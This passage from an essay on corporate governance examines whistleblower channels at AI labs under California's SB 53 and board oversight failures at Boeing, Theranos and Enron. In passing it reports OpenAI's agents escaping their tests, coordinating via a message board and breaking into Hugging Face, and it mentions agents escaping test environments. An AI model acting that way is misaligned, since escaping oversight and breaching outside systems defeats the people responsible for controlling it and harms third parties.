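- The company's activities present a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
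- The company has broken SB 53 itself, for example by ignoring its own published safety framework or making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

The law protects employees who report any breach of SB 53, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The Public Press described it too narrowly when it reported that the law generally protects employees only once a safety problem has hurt someone, unless they predict a catastrophe.

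The company must let covered employees report anonymously and must update them every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, this duty does not apply "with respect to that officer or director".

The quarterly rule is the most useful part for an independent director because the law calls for sharing the disclosures themselves, and a table of numbers might not satisfy it. But the rule still allows long delays. If someone had reported the message board that OpenAI's agents were using in late May 2026, the company could have waited until late August, a month after the agents broke into Hugging Face, to show directors the report.

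### A report about a chief executive

Suppose a safety researcher believes that the chief executive ordered the release of a model without a test that the company's published framework requires.

1. The researcher files an anonymous report. Skipping the test would breach the framework and therefore SB 53, so the complaint qualifies.
2. Whoever runs the channel reads it, notices that it accuses an officer, and leaves the chief executive off the distribution list.
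3. Within three months, the company shares the report and its response with the other officers and the directors.
4. The researcher gets monthly updates and can go to California's attorney general at any point.

Step two depends on employees who ultimately work for the accused chief executive. The exception removes the company's duty to show the chief executive the report, but it doesn't expressly forbid anyone from doing so. If an employee blames "leadership" without naming anyone, the report might go to the chief executive as usual. In step three, the other officers also receive the report, and most of them probably answer to the chief executive. Independent directors would be unwise to assume that the chief executive doesn't know what a report says.

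The law also refers only to the developer's own directors. At OpenAI, Kolter and Christiano sit on the foundation's board, not the company's, so they would have to get the reports through Kolter's contractual right to information or their seats as observers. Anthropic's trustees are not directors either. If xAI, a SpaceX subsidiary, counts as the developer, showing the reports to xAI's directors might satisfy the law, even if SpaceX's independent directors never saw them.

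An employee could skip the internal reporting channel and write to one independent director, but it is unclear whether SB 53 would protect that employee from retaliation. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, someone with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. A single director arguably has no authority over the employee, because the board's authority over everyone at the company belongs to the directors as a group.

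Most of what worried OpenAI's directors in 2023 would not have qualified for the channel. The table shows how SB 53 and OpenAI's current policy would apply to some similar complaints.

| Complaint about a chief executive | SB 53 channel | OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hid results showing that a model could help make a biological weapon | Yes, if the danger is specific and substantial | Yes |
| Skipped a test that the published framework requires | Yes | Yes |
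| Misreported the lawyers' view of a model that then went through review anyway | Probably not | Perhaps, if it broke a company policy |
| Did not tell the board about owning a company-branded fund | No | Yes, as a possible conflict of interest |
| Told executives different things and set them against each other | No | Probably not, if it is purely interpersonal |

SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a chief executive who lies to the board about such a risk is arguably breaking the law. No court seems to have decided whether the rule covers what executives tell their own directors. To report dishonesty about other matters to the board, an employee has to rely on the company's policy or on knowing a director personally.

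### The policies that labs have published

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is broader than the law. Both employees and contractors can use it, and it covers fraud, harassment and undisclosed conflicts of interest as well as AI safety. People who report anonymously through the Integrity Line can exchange messages with the compliance team, and OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that could identify them.

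Under OpenAI's policy, misconduct complaints go to an investigator after a check for conflicts of interest, and the company "may" notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious enough. The investigator reports the findings to "the appropriate manager". If the complaint is about Altman, the findings would presumably have to go to the board, but this is not stated in the policy.

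Safety concerns get a lighter review, which OpenAI does not consider a formal investigation. The compliance team and subject experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may then send the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee, or conclude that the right people have already dealt with it. Compliance could therefore reasonably close a case in which executives had heard a warning and overruled it, even though an independent director would probably want to hear about such a disagreement.

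AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier lab has published. It also points out that the policy does not commit OpenAI to quarterly reports to directors, monthly updates, or a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this in practice, but an employee deciding whether to report Altman can't tell from the policy whether it does.

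Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers only suspected breaches of its scaling policy and leaves other misconduct to documents that Anthropic had not made public. xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no whistleblowing policy by January 2026.

SB 53 gives employees no way to check that a reporting channel is anonymous. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that companies can probably work out who wrote a report, especially if only a small safety team may use the channel, and that the law does not explicitly stop them from trying. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" to believe what they report. Someone with an honest but poorly founded concern could therefore use the channel properly, be identified and fired, and have no claim under SB 53.

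The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, also takes anonymous reports online. A company's directors may not learn of a report until the office contacts the company.

### Evidence from 2026

Nobody outside the labs knows how many people have used these channels. Starting in January 2027, California's attorney general must publish yearly totals of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. Those totals will not show how many reports stayed inside a company or what directors did with them.

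The best-documented warnings of 2026 went to executives. Months before OpenAI's agents escaped their tests, two employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), based on messages its reporters saw, reports that executives wanted the tests to move quickly so the models could be released on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. It is not publicly known whether either employee used the Integrity Line or any director saw the emails. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who say staff had raised security concerns internally since before ChatGPT's launch.

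Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Balesni says he had worked with executives and the board on an agreement between companies to keep AI systems' reasoning understandable. He also says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). Koch runs the nonprofit that assessed OpenAI's policy, which also campaigns for whistleblowers, so his commentary is not neutral.

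OpenAI has published no evidence for its version, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. The directors can find out by demanding the access logs, the messages and the reasons that managers gave at the time. They have a practical reason to, because other staff will probably take the case as a sign of what happens to people who talk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect the company's whistleblowers.

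SB 53 might not help the three even if their account is correct, because it does not list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected reports. The law strongly protects reports that do qualify. Once an employee shows that such a report contributed to a firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway.

### Research on hotlines and whistleblowers

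Most research on internal reporting covers ordinary listed companies. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million reports made by employees of US public companies through systems run by NAVEX, the provider Anthropic also uses. An increase of one standard deviation in reporting was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% lower settlement amounts over the next three years.

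The correlation may exist because well-run companies both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. Still, it suggests that directors should not be reassured by a hotline that hardly anyone uses. Lawsuits are a poor measure of AI safety, because a lab could run a dangerous test many times before anyone had grounds to sue.

For *Paper versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes contacted the hotlines of nearly 250 companies with inquiries about possible misconduct and ran into obstacles to reporting at about a fifth of them. He tested whether a report could be submitted, but not whether an accurate account of it reached a director. Directors at an AI lab could easily test both by submitting a harmless report about a senior executive and seeing when, and in what form, it reached them.

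*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). In health care, where whistleblowers can collect a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their duties significantly changed.

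The sample includes only frauds that somebody exposed, and it covers only exposure to the outside world, so it cannot show how often employees warned a board first. Still, the difference between industries suggests that money strongly influences whether employees report fraud. At AI labs, money mostly discourages reporting, because staff often own valuable equity that a scandal could damage and SB 53 pays no rewards.

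### Anonymity and checking

Directors can't judge how reliable an anonymous author is. They also can't tell whether two anonymous reports come from two witnesses or from one person writing twice, so they should be slow to count the second as corroboration.

Anonymous reports are easier to investigate when the system lets investigators write back to ask what the reporter saw, who else was there and where the documents are. The reporter may refuse to answer because each detail narrows the list of people who could have written the report. Someone who says they attended a four-person meeting, for example, has nearly identified themselves. OpenAI's policy says the company may drop a misconduct report that is too vague, which makes it easiest to ignore the employees who protect themselves most carefully.

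Directors have less need to trust a report's author when they can check the claims against records. If an anonymous employee gives the date of a test and the name of the results file, a director knows what to demand under section 220(d), and the file is equally good evidence whoever pointed to it. This works well for a skipped safety test but badly for a private conversation, where the only evidence may be the word of someone the directors cannot question.

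For complaints of that kind, confidentiality is usually better than anonymity. The employee gives their name to one independent director or to an outside lawyer hired by the board, who can then question the employee, examine their motives and find other witnesses without telling management who complained. The employee has to trust that person, and the board should agree with the employee in advance on what happens if it acts on the complaint and staff ask why. The directors who fired Altman had no such agreement with Murati.

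## Boeing: safety information with no route to the board

An employee's warning helps directors only if it reaches them. Shareholders of the aircraft maker Boeing alleged that the company had no way of getting safety warnings to its board when two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS pushed the plane's nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Before the first crash, the pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS.

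The shareholders used their right to inspect company records, got hundreds of thousands of pages, and then sued the directors for breaching their duty of oversight. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery let the claim against the directors go ahead, but not the one against Boeing's officers. As in the Blue Bell case, the lack of safety discussion in the records counted against the directors. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, counted her ruling among a recent series on failures of board oversight. Zurn had to accept the complaint's allegations as true at that stage, and the parties settled before a trial could test them.

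### What directors received before the crashes

Boeing's board had five standing committees, and none of their charters mentioned aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt mostly with financial risk. Some airline boards already had safety committees that Boeing's directors could have copied.

Safety was not a regular item on the full board's agenda either. According to the complaint, directors spent their meetings on matters such as production, costs and sales. Executives sent the board frequent business reports and could choose whether to mention safety in them, and the board had no rule about which warnings executives had to pass on. Zurn did not accept that management's occasional mentions of safety amounted to a reporting system.

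Boeing employees could raise safety concerns internally, and internal groups reviewed some of them, but the company had no procedure for sending the complaints or reviews to the directors. If an engineer had worried in 2017 that MCAS relied on one sensor, the directors would have heard about it only if every manager in between chose to pass the concern on.

### From the first crash to the second

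The first plane, operated by Lion Air, crashed on October 29, 2018. According to the complaint, Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive and chairman, first wrote to the board about it a week later and assured directors that the 737 MAX was safe. In mid-November The Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had withheld information about MCAS from airlines and pilots. Muilenburg rejected the criticism. He held an optional phone call for directors on November 23, the day after Thanksgiving.

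The complaint alleges that the board focused on the business at its December meeting. In February 2019 the directors considered their own investigation but decided to wait for the regulators to finish theirs. The second plane, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on March 10. Within days a director, Arthur Collins, suggested devoting a board meeting to safety and quality. In April, more than five months after the first crash, the board set up a temporary committee to examine how Boeing designed and built its aircraft.

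The newspaper had given directors a specific claim that conflicted with what their chief executive was telling them. They seem to have heard his answer and not investigated further, whereas OpenAI's directors in 2023 acted without hearing Altman's answer. Boeing's directors could have tested part of the claim by asking for the pilots' manual and checking whether it mentioned MCAS. They could also have asked Boeing's engineers how many sensors MCAS used.

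In the directors' defense, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had far more expertise than they did and also let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash. But while the FAA was deciding whether the plane could fly, the directors also had to decide whether to keep trusting Muilenburg's account of it. Zurn concluded that the complaint, if true, described a warning the board should have "heeded but instead ignored", as quoted by the shareholder advisory firm ISS.

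The complaint also accused David Calhoun, who had been the board's lead independent director, of misdescribing the board's response to the Lion Air crash. In interviews in November 2019, Calhoun said that the directors had met very quickly after the crash and had considered grounding the plane. For the purpose of the ruling, Zurn accepted the allegation that this was false. In the *Director Defendants’ Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors replied that she had only a partial record and that they were confident the full record, including complete transcripts of Calhoun's remarks, would help them. No court later decided whether it did.

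### The settlement

The directors settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that represented the shareholders, calls it the largest cash settlement of an oversight claim in a Delaware court. Thomas DiNapoli, who oversees a New York State pension fund that sued, hoped the reforms would protect the public "against future tragedy", according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement*.

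The reforms dealt with nearly every gap alleged in the complaint. Boeing also agreed to separate the jobs of chief executive and chair and to have at least three directors with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety. In a ruling on a later lawsuit, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, Zurn (2026) described how the new system worked.

| Missing in 2018, according to the complaint | In place by 2022–2023 |
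|---|---|
| A committee responsible for aircraft safety | An Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors, which met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024 |
| Safety as a regular agenda item | Safety discussed at every board meeting, with a separate update from the chief aerospace safety officer twice a year |
| A rule on passing warnings to directors | Notice of significant incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as reasonably practicable |
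| A route for employees' complaints | A reporting system called Speak Up and an ombudsperson, with summaries for the committee |

Employees gained the least from these changes. The ombudsperson was supposed to be a "neutral third party" for people who feared retaliation, according to PropertyCasualty360's *D&O policy responds to Boeing's 737 Max settlement* (2021), but reported to an executive, the chief aerospace safety officer. Directors received updates on how Speak Up was working and sometimes heard about a particular report, such as one on incorrectly installed fasteners on a wing. An employee who had been ignored still had no obvious way to reach an independent director.

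### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet, shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries, and the plane landed safely. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening where some versions of the aircraft have an emergency exit. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, found that four bolts were already missing when Boeing delivered the plane.

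NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) reconstructs how the plug came to be missing its bolts. The plane's body arrived at Boeing's factory with defective rivets, and in September 2023 workers removed the bolts and opened the plug to reach them. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which would have prompted an inspection once the plug was back in place, but nobody created one. Other workers closed the plug without the bolts, and nobody inspected it. Nobody experienced with door plugs was on duty when it was opened or when it was closed. Investigators still did not know who had done the work 17 months after the accident, according to WBHM's *NTSB faults Boeing for lack of safety protocols in 737 Max door*.

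By then Boeing's directors had been getting detailed safety reports for about two years. They knew that the company had lost experienced workers during the pandemic, and that defects from Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier that made the plane's body, were causing extra repairs. They also learned from the 2023 compliance report that workers were still incorrectly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and that efforts to stop this had not yet shown "meaningful improvement".

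The directors had therefore heard about most of the conditions that led to the accident, but apparently not about the removal records. Boeing's instructions for removing parts were so confusing that workers had been violating them for at least ten years. The directors learned from compliance reports in 2022 and 2023 that the FAA had sent letters of investigation and notices of formal action. The shareholders did not show that anyone had told the directors what those letters were about.

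A director could have asked to read the letters, the second of the five steps of checking. This might not have been enough, since the NTSB found that the FAA's records systems made it hard for the agency to notice repeated problems with removals. But a director who saw several letters about the same procedure would have had good reason to ask about it.

Many of the reports drew on Boeing's safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and reducing hazards. The NTSB concluded in *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) that this system was inadequate in the two years before the accident and did not identify risks in advance. Even if management passed on everything the system produced, the directors would still miss a danger it had not found.

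The reforms did make the board respond much faster after the accident. The Aerospace Safety Committee met within a day and twice more the following week, and it planned for some members to join a factory inspection on January 18. Meanwhile, the FAA started a special audit and by early March had identified 97 alleged rule violations at Boeing and Spirit.

### Why the second lawsuit failed

Shareholders sued again over the door plug, and Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. The shareholders made 95 pages of allegations about reports to the board, arguing that nearly every update on manufacturing risks had been a red flag. Zurn thought the reports contained, at most, "yellow flags" about general risks, many of which management was already trying to reduce. Some reports, such as those about tools and debris left in aircraft, had not been shown to be connected with the accident.

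Her reasoning is sensible. If courts treated a large volume of safety reports as evidence against directors, boards would have a strong reason to ask for fewer. But the case also shows that satisfying the duty of oversight is much easier than finding the problem that matters. The directors who won an early dismissal had received a great deal of safety information, and another serious failure still occurred. In 2021, directors who allegedly received almost none had faced a possible trial.

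The ruling doesn't show that the reforms were useless. Nobody knows how many defects the new committee helped prevent, and one accident isn't enough to tell. The Justice Department decided that Boeing had breached a 2021 agreement requiring it to improve its compliance program, but a federal judge who later rejected a proposed guilty plea found it unclear what Boeing had done to breach that agreement.

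### What employees thought of the reporting system

Seven weeks after the accident, a panel of industry and government experts published a review of Boeing's safety culture that Congress had ordered in 2020. The panel examined seven surveys and more than 4,000 pages of documents and conducted over 250 interviews, according to its report to the FAA. Koenig (2024), of The Associated Press, reports that the panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers. Employees who checked aircraft on the FAA's behalf doubted that they could raise problems without retaliation.

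Axios' *Review finds "disconnect" between Boeing management and staff on safety* (2024) reports that employees also distrusted Speak Up's promise of anonymity and preferred to go to their own managers. Those complaints go further only if the managers pass them on. AIN's *Boeing Missing Key Elements of Safety Culture* (2024) reports that the panel could not find a "consistent and clear" reporting channel, and that employees did not know which of several systems to use. Boeing said it would carefully review the findings and learn from them.

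These interviews cast doubt on a number that directors had seen a few weeks before the accident. On December 7, 2023, management told the Aerospace Safety Committee that employees had filed fewer Speak Up reports that year than in 2022. The drop could equally have meant that the factories were getting safer or that workers had given up on the system. Directors could not tell which from the number alone. They would have had to talk to factory workers without managers in the room, as the expert panel did.

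The second lawsuit also described several cases of alleged retaliation against whistleblowers. The shareholders did not allege that the board knew about any of these cases, so Zurn did not count them as warnings to the directors. The board received reports on anti-retaliation programs, but such reports could describe a program's progress without including complaints from people who said it had failed them.

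### What carries over to AI labs

Boeing's directors had outside help that directors at AI labs mostly lack. The FAA must approve an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it, and Boeing must build each plane to that design. Once investigators learned that workers had opened the door plug, they knew a removal record should exist and could treat its absence as evidence. AI companies largely choose their own safety tests, so if a lab never planned a particular test, a director can't tell from its files that the test is missing.

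Accident investigators also gave Boeing's board an account that did not depend on the company's executives. They recovered the door plug from a Portland neighborhood and determined from physical evidence that the bolts had been missing. NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* lists their 19 recommendations, including an independent review of Boeing's safety culture. No permanent public body investigates AI accidents in this way. Outside researchers did study why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but nobody has to arrange such a study next time.

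Aircraft failures are also easier to count than AI failures. Boeing's directors could see how much debris workers left in each plane and whether the amount was falling. An AI lab can count how often agents escape a test environment, but only if people notice the escapes and agree on what counts as one. Even good data on last year's models may not help much in predicting how a more capable model will behave.

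These differences make safety easier for a board to oversee in aviation than at an AI lab, but Boeing's board still missed a procedure that had been going wrong for a decade. AI labs could adopt some of Boeing's reforms without waiting for a regulator. One is the rule that directors hear about a significant incident within 24 hours, which would suit a body like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Boeing also hid debris in aircraft to test whether inspectors would find it. A lab's directors could similarly ask for a known fault to be put into a safety evaluation and see whether anyone tells them about it.

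## Theranos and Enron: written warnings from insiders

Boeing's directors allegedly had no system for hearing about safety problems. By contrast, at the blood-testing company Theranos and the energy trader Enron, an employee at each company warned the chief executive in writing, and at least one outside director at each heard about the warning. Both warnings failed, partly because the chief executives had a lot to lose if the employees were right. At Theranos, the director who heard the warning also could not judge the evidence. At Enron, the lawyers who investigated had agreed not to question the accounting that the warning was about.

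### Tyler Shultz's email to Elizabeth Holmes

Theranos advertised blood tests that needed only a few drops from a finger. In 2011 one of its directors, former US secretary of state George Shultz, introduced his grandson Tyler to Elizabeth Holmes, the chief executive, according to Dark Daily's *Theranos Whistleblower Tyler Shultz Celebrates Former CEO Elizabeth Holmes Guilty Verdict* (2022). Tyler, then a biology student at Stanford, interned at Theranos and later worked there full-time for eight months as a research engineer.

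The Wikipedia article *Tyler Shultz* reports that he and several colleagues, including Erika Cheung, found manipulated data and faulty results in syphilis tests. He also found that the laboratory was ignoring failed quality-control checks. Staff do these checks by testing a sample whose correct result they already know. If the machine gets it wrong, they should fix the problem before testing patients' blood.

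Shultz emailed his concerns to Holmes in April 2014. Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, the company's president, replied and belittled his mathematics and his knowledge of laboratory science. Balwani was a poor choice to judge Shultz or his complaint. He had lent Theranos money to keep it afloat, and Holmes later told the Securities and Exchange Commission that he had no qualifications in laboratory testing, Good Morning America reports. Shultz resigned soon after Balwani's reply.

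Longreads' *Theranos Whistleblower Shook the Company and His Family* (2016) reports that he also complained anonymously to New York officials who ran a proficiency-testing program, which checks laboratories' accuracy by sending them samples to test. He warned his grandfather as well.

George Shultz did not side with his grandson, and their relationship became strained. He had introduced the two people in the dispute and was close to both. He had his grandson's account and the company's, but no training to help him choose between them. He could have passed the complaint to a director unrelated to anyone involved, or asked for evidence that did not depend on believing either side.

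### Checking a blood test without laboratory training

Theranos's directors and advisers were known mostly for work outside laboratory testing. In November 2015, a few weeks after The Wall Street Journal questioned the company's technology, Holmes sent a group of them a message she had written for shareholders. The recipients included a former defense secretary, William Perry, and a retired admiral, Gary Roughead. Two others, Bill Frist and Bill Foege, were doctors, but neither specialized in laboratory testing.

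These people had a lot of experience judging leaders but much less judging blood tests. Holmes impressed many who met her, and each of them may have been reassured by the presence of the others. The emails from Theranos (2015), later a court exhibit, include a reply signed "Jim", apparently from the retired general James Mattis. He praised the work of Holmes and her team and asked whether board members could pass her material on "to help calm the waters". One email can't show what else he did to check the allegations, but he was proposing to use the chief executive's own documents to answer questions about her honesty.

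The directors could have checked the tests without understanding the machines. Theranos sold its tests to the public, so the directors could have asked volunteers to give blood for Theranos and for an established laboratory during the same visit. They could also have split blood samples between Theranos and another laboratory and compared the results. For a test with a yes-or-no answer, they could have used blood from patients whose infections other laboratories had already confirmed.

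A fairly small trial can expose a bad test. Suppose a company claims that its test detects 95% of infections, and the directors send it 20 positive samples without saying that they are positive. If the claim is true, the test should miss about one, and it will miss five or more only about once in 390 such trials. Five misses would therefore be strong evidence that the claim is false. A director could follow this reasoning without knowing any chemistry.

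When a test measures an amount, such as a cholesterol level, even good laboratories get slightly different results from the same blood. The directors would have needed an outside expert to decide in advance how large a difference mattered. They would also have had to ask which machine produced each result, because Theranos ran some tests on other manufacturers' equipment.

Calling the head of the laboratory would have been even easier. Adam Rosendorff, who held that job when Shultz complained, testified that he had raised concerns about accuracy with Holmes and Balwani. Dark Daily reports that he at one point asked Balwani to take his name off the laboratory's license so that he would not be legally responsible for its problems. A director who heard this from Rosendorff would not have needed to judge whether Shultz, a recent graduate, was good at mathematics.

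Outsiders eventually checked Theranos's results. An outside study published in March 2016 found that some were systematically too low, according to The Verge Today. Federal inspectors found the same problem in the laboratory's own quality-control data for a blood-clotting test, and found that unlicensed staff had reviewed patients' results. Theranos (2016) replied in a statement to The Wall Street Journal that the deficiencies concerned how it had used certain technologies, not their "fundamental integrity", and that most of them did not involve its own technologies. That distinction may have mattered to investors, but patients could have received wrong results either way.

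### Sherron Watkins's letter to Kenneth Lay

Enron owned stakes in young technology businesses whose value had soared, and it wanted to protect those gains. Companies normally do this with a hedge, paying an outsider to cover the loss if the price falls. Enron instead made its hedges with four entities called the Raptors, which held mostly Enron's own stock. Enron could treat the Raptors as independent because of a small outside investment from LJM2, a partnership run by Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow.

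When the technology investments lost value, the Raptors owed Enron the difference, and Enron recorded this as income. But the Raptors could pay only with Enron stock, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) calculated in *Report of Investigation* that the Raptors provided $532 million of the $650 million in pre-tax earnings that Enron reported for the second half of 2000. Then Enron's share price also fell, and the Raptors could no longer pay.

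Sherron Watkins, an accountant, started working for Fastow in June 2001 and had to list assets that Enron might sell. She testified under oath to a U.S. House committee in February 2002 that she noticed the problem within three or four weeks. The Raptors owed Enron more than $700 million, and she could not find any outsider who had lost that money. She admitted that hindsight helped, because the Raptors were already in trouble by then.

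Watkins expected to lose her job if she confronted Fastow or Jeffrey Skilling, the chief executive, so she did not. In mid-August Skilling suddenly resigned, and Kenneth Lay, the chairman, took over again as chief executive. Watkins sent Lay an anonymous one-page letter questioning the accounting and warning that Enron might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". She then identified herself, met him on August 22 and urged him to find out who had lost the $700 million. Any director could have asked the same question without understanding how the Raptors worked.

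Lay was a better person to receive the letter than Fastow, and Watkins believed that others had deceived him. But Lay had approved Fastow's partnerships and three of the four Raptors, and he was trying to steady a company whose chief executive had just left. He told investigators that he found the letter thoughtful and alarming. He gave it to Enron's general counsel, James Derrick, though he could have taken it straight to the board's audit committee and let the committee choose the investigators.

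An earlier warning never reached Lay. According to notes that Enron's treasurer, Jeffrey McMahon, says he used at a meeting with Skilling in March 2000, McMahon told Skilling that Fastow was pressing him to accept deals that were bad for Enron. Skilling recalled that they discussed only McMahon's pay. McMahon soon moved to another job at Enron, and neither man told Lay or the board about the problem.

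Watkins also had reason to fear the people she accused. She testified that another executive, Cindy Olson, told her Fastow wanted to fire her and seize her computer. Lay let her transfer out of Fastow's group. Graczyk reports in *Outside law firm probed complaints* that Max Hendrick, one of the lawyers who investigated her complaint, testified in 2006 that they had found no evidence that Enron sought to retaliate. Both accounts can be true, since Fastow did not get her fired.

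### An investigation that left out the accounting

Watkins asked Lay not to use Vinson & Elkins, Enron's regular law firm, because it had worked on some of the deals she was questioning. Lay and Derrick chose it anyway. Derrick later said they had recognized this disadvantage, but the firm knew the partnerships and could work quickly. They wanted only a preliminary inquiry to decide whether Enron needed a full, independent one.

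*Understanding Enron's Transactions II*, by the law professors Baird and Picker (2002), reproduces the letter in which the firm reported its findings. The letter sets out the limits that the lawyers had agreed with Derrick.

| Limit on the investigation | What the lawyers could miss as a result |
|---|---|
| No second-guessing of the accounting advice from Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor | Whether the Raptors' income was real |
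| No detailed analysis of every transaction | Whether Enron had received fair terms |
| No interviews with former employees or outsiders connected to the partnerships | Evidence from people who no longer depended on Enron |
| No full-scale search for evidence of the kind used in a lawsuit | Documents that nobody volunteered |

The lawyers interviewed Watkins, eight Enron officers and two Andersen partners. Most of the officers were very senior, and several, including Fastow, had approved or run the deals. The lawyers also gave Watkins's letters to Andersen for comment, so the auditor was reviewing its own work. When the lawyers questioned Watkins for about three hours in September, no one told her about the limits.

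Like Sutskever's memo about Altman, her letters combined facts with rumors. One rumor was that Skilling had promised Fastow that his partnership would never lose money. Another was that the partnership had recovered its whole investment in the Raptors through a cash fee. She told the lawyers that she had no first-hand knowledge of either. Fastow denied the promise, and the fees turned out to be far too small to have recovered the investment.

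But the lawyers also learned that Fastow's partnership had got its money back from each Raptor through an early deal involving Enron stock. Watkins had the mechanism wrong, but she was right that the supposedly independent investor had little left to lose. An investigator who tests only the exact wording of a rumor can therefore disprove it and still miss the problem. The later investigation also found some evidence that Enron had promised to protect Fastow's partnerships from losses in three other deals.

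Vinson & Elkins concluded that the facts did not justify a wider investigation by independent lawyers and auditors. None of the people it interviewed could name a deal that had been bad for Enron. In its letter, the firm described the accounting as "creative and aggressive" but reported that nobody had reason to think it technically improper. Watkins wanted the lawyers to answer the question "Who ultimately bears this loss?", but they included it in a section on "bad cosmetics" as something a newspaper might ask.

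The directors heard about this late and mostly through oral briefings. The lawyers briefed Lay and Derrick on September 21, and then Robert Jaedicke, the audit committee chair. They gave the full committee an oral summary in early October and sent their written report to Derrick on October 15. The next day, Enron announced a $544 million charge against earnings and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity, both connected with Fastow's partnership.

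As a retired accounting professor, Jaedicke was much better placed to judge this warning than George Shultz was to judge a blood test. But expertise is little use to a director who receives only a conclusion. No accountant outside Andersen had checked the Raptors, and Jaedicke's committee could have asked whether one had.

Powers and colleagues concluded that the scope and method of the inquiry had "largely predetermined" its result. They found the worst problems in the Raptors only by examining the deals in detail and consulting their own accountants, two steps that Vinson & Elkins had agreed to leave out. With a better inquiry in August, the directors could have learned the truth a few weeks earlier and had a chance to tell investors themselves. It probably could not have saved Enron, because the losses already existed.

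### The directors' defense

Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Its directors said that executives and advisers had misled them, and there was good evidence for this. Fastow told a board committee that he spent about three hours a week on the partnerships. Several directors expected him to earn only modest sums from them, but he received at least $30 million. Nobody appears to have told the board when executives propped up the Raptors in March 2001 with more than $800 million in contracts for Enron stock.

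In February 2001 Andersen's lead partner for Enron also reassured the directors, telling the audit committee that the auditors would approve the accounts without reservations. According to documents that Congress released, other Andersen partners had voiced serious doubts within the firm about the partnerships. The investigators thought the board had reasonably relied on Andersen's professional judgment.

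The board set up this investigation in October 2001, and the investigators took some care over their own conflicts of interest. William Powers and Raymond Troubh had joined the board only after the scandal began. Herbert Winokur, who had been a director throughout, took no part in judging the board, and Powers, who ran a law school that received money from Vinson & Elkins, took no part in judging that firm. Their lawyers came from a predecessor of WilmerHale, the firm that later reviewed Altman's dismissal. They interviewed more than 65 people, though Fastow answered very few questions and Watkins declined to be interviewed.

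Powers and Troubh accepted only part of the directors' defense. They did not blame the board for information that executives had withheld, but they did blame it "for failing to demand more information" and for not trying to understand what it had received. The directors had knowingly let their chief financial officer do business with the company on behalf of his own partnerships. That risk meant they needed to check the deals much more closely than usual, but the committees' annual reviews reportedly lasted ten to fifteen minutes.

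In July 2002, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* that the directors had known about many of the risky practices and had ignored more than a dozen warning signs over several years. This is a stronger charge than being too trusting. However, the subcommittee was writing after the bankruptcy, when it was easier to see which warning signs mattered.

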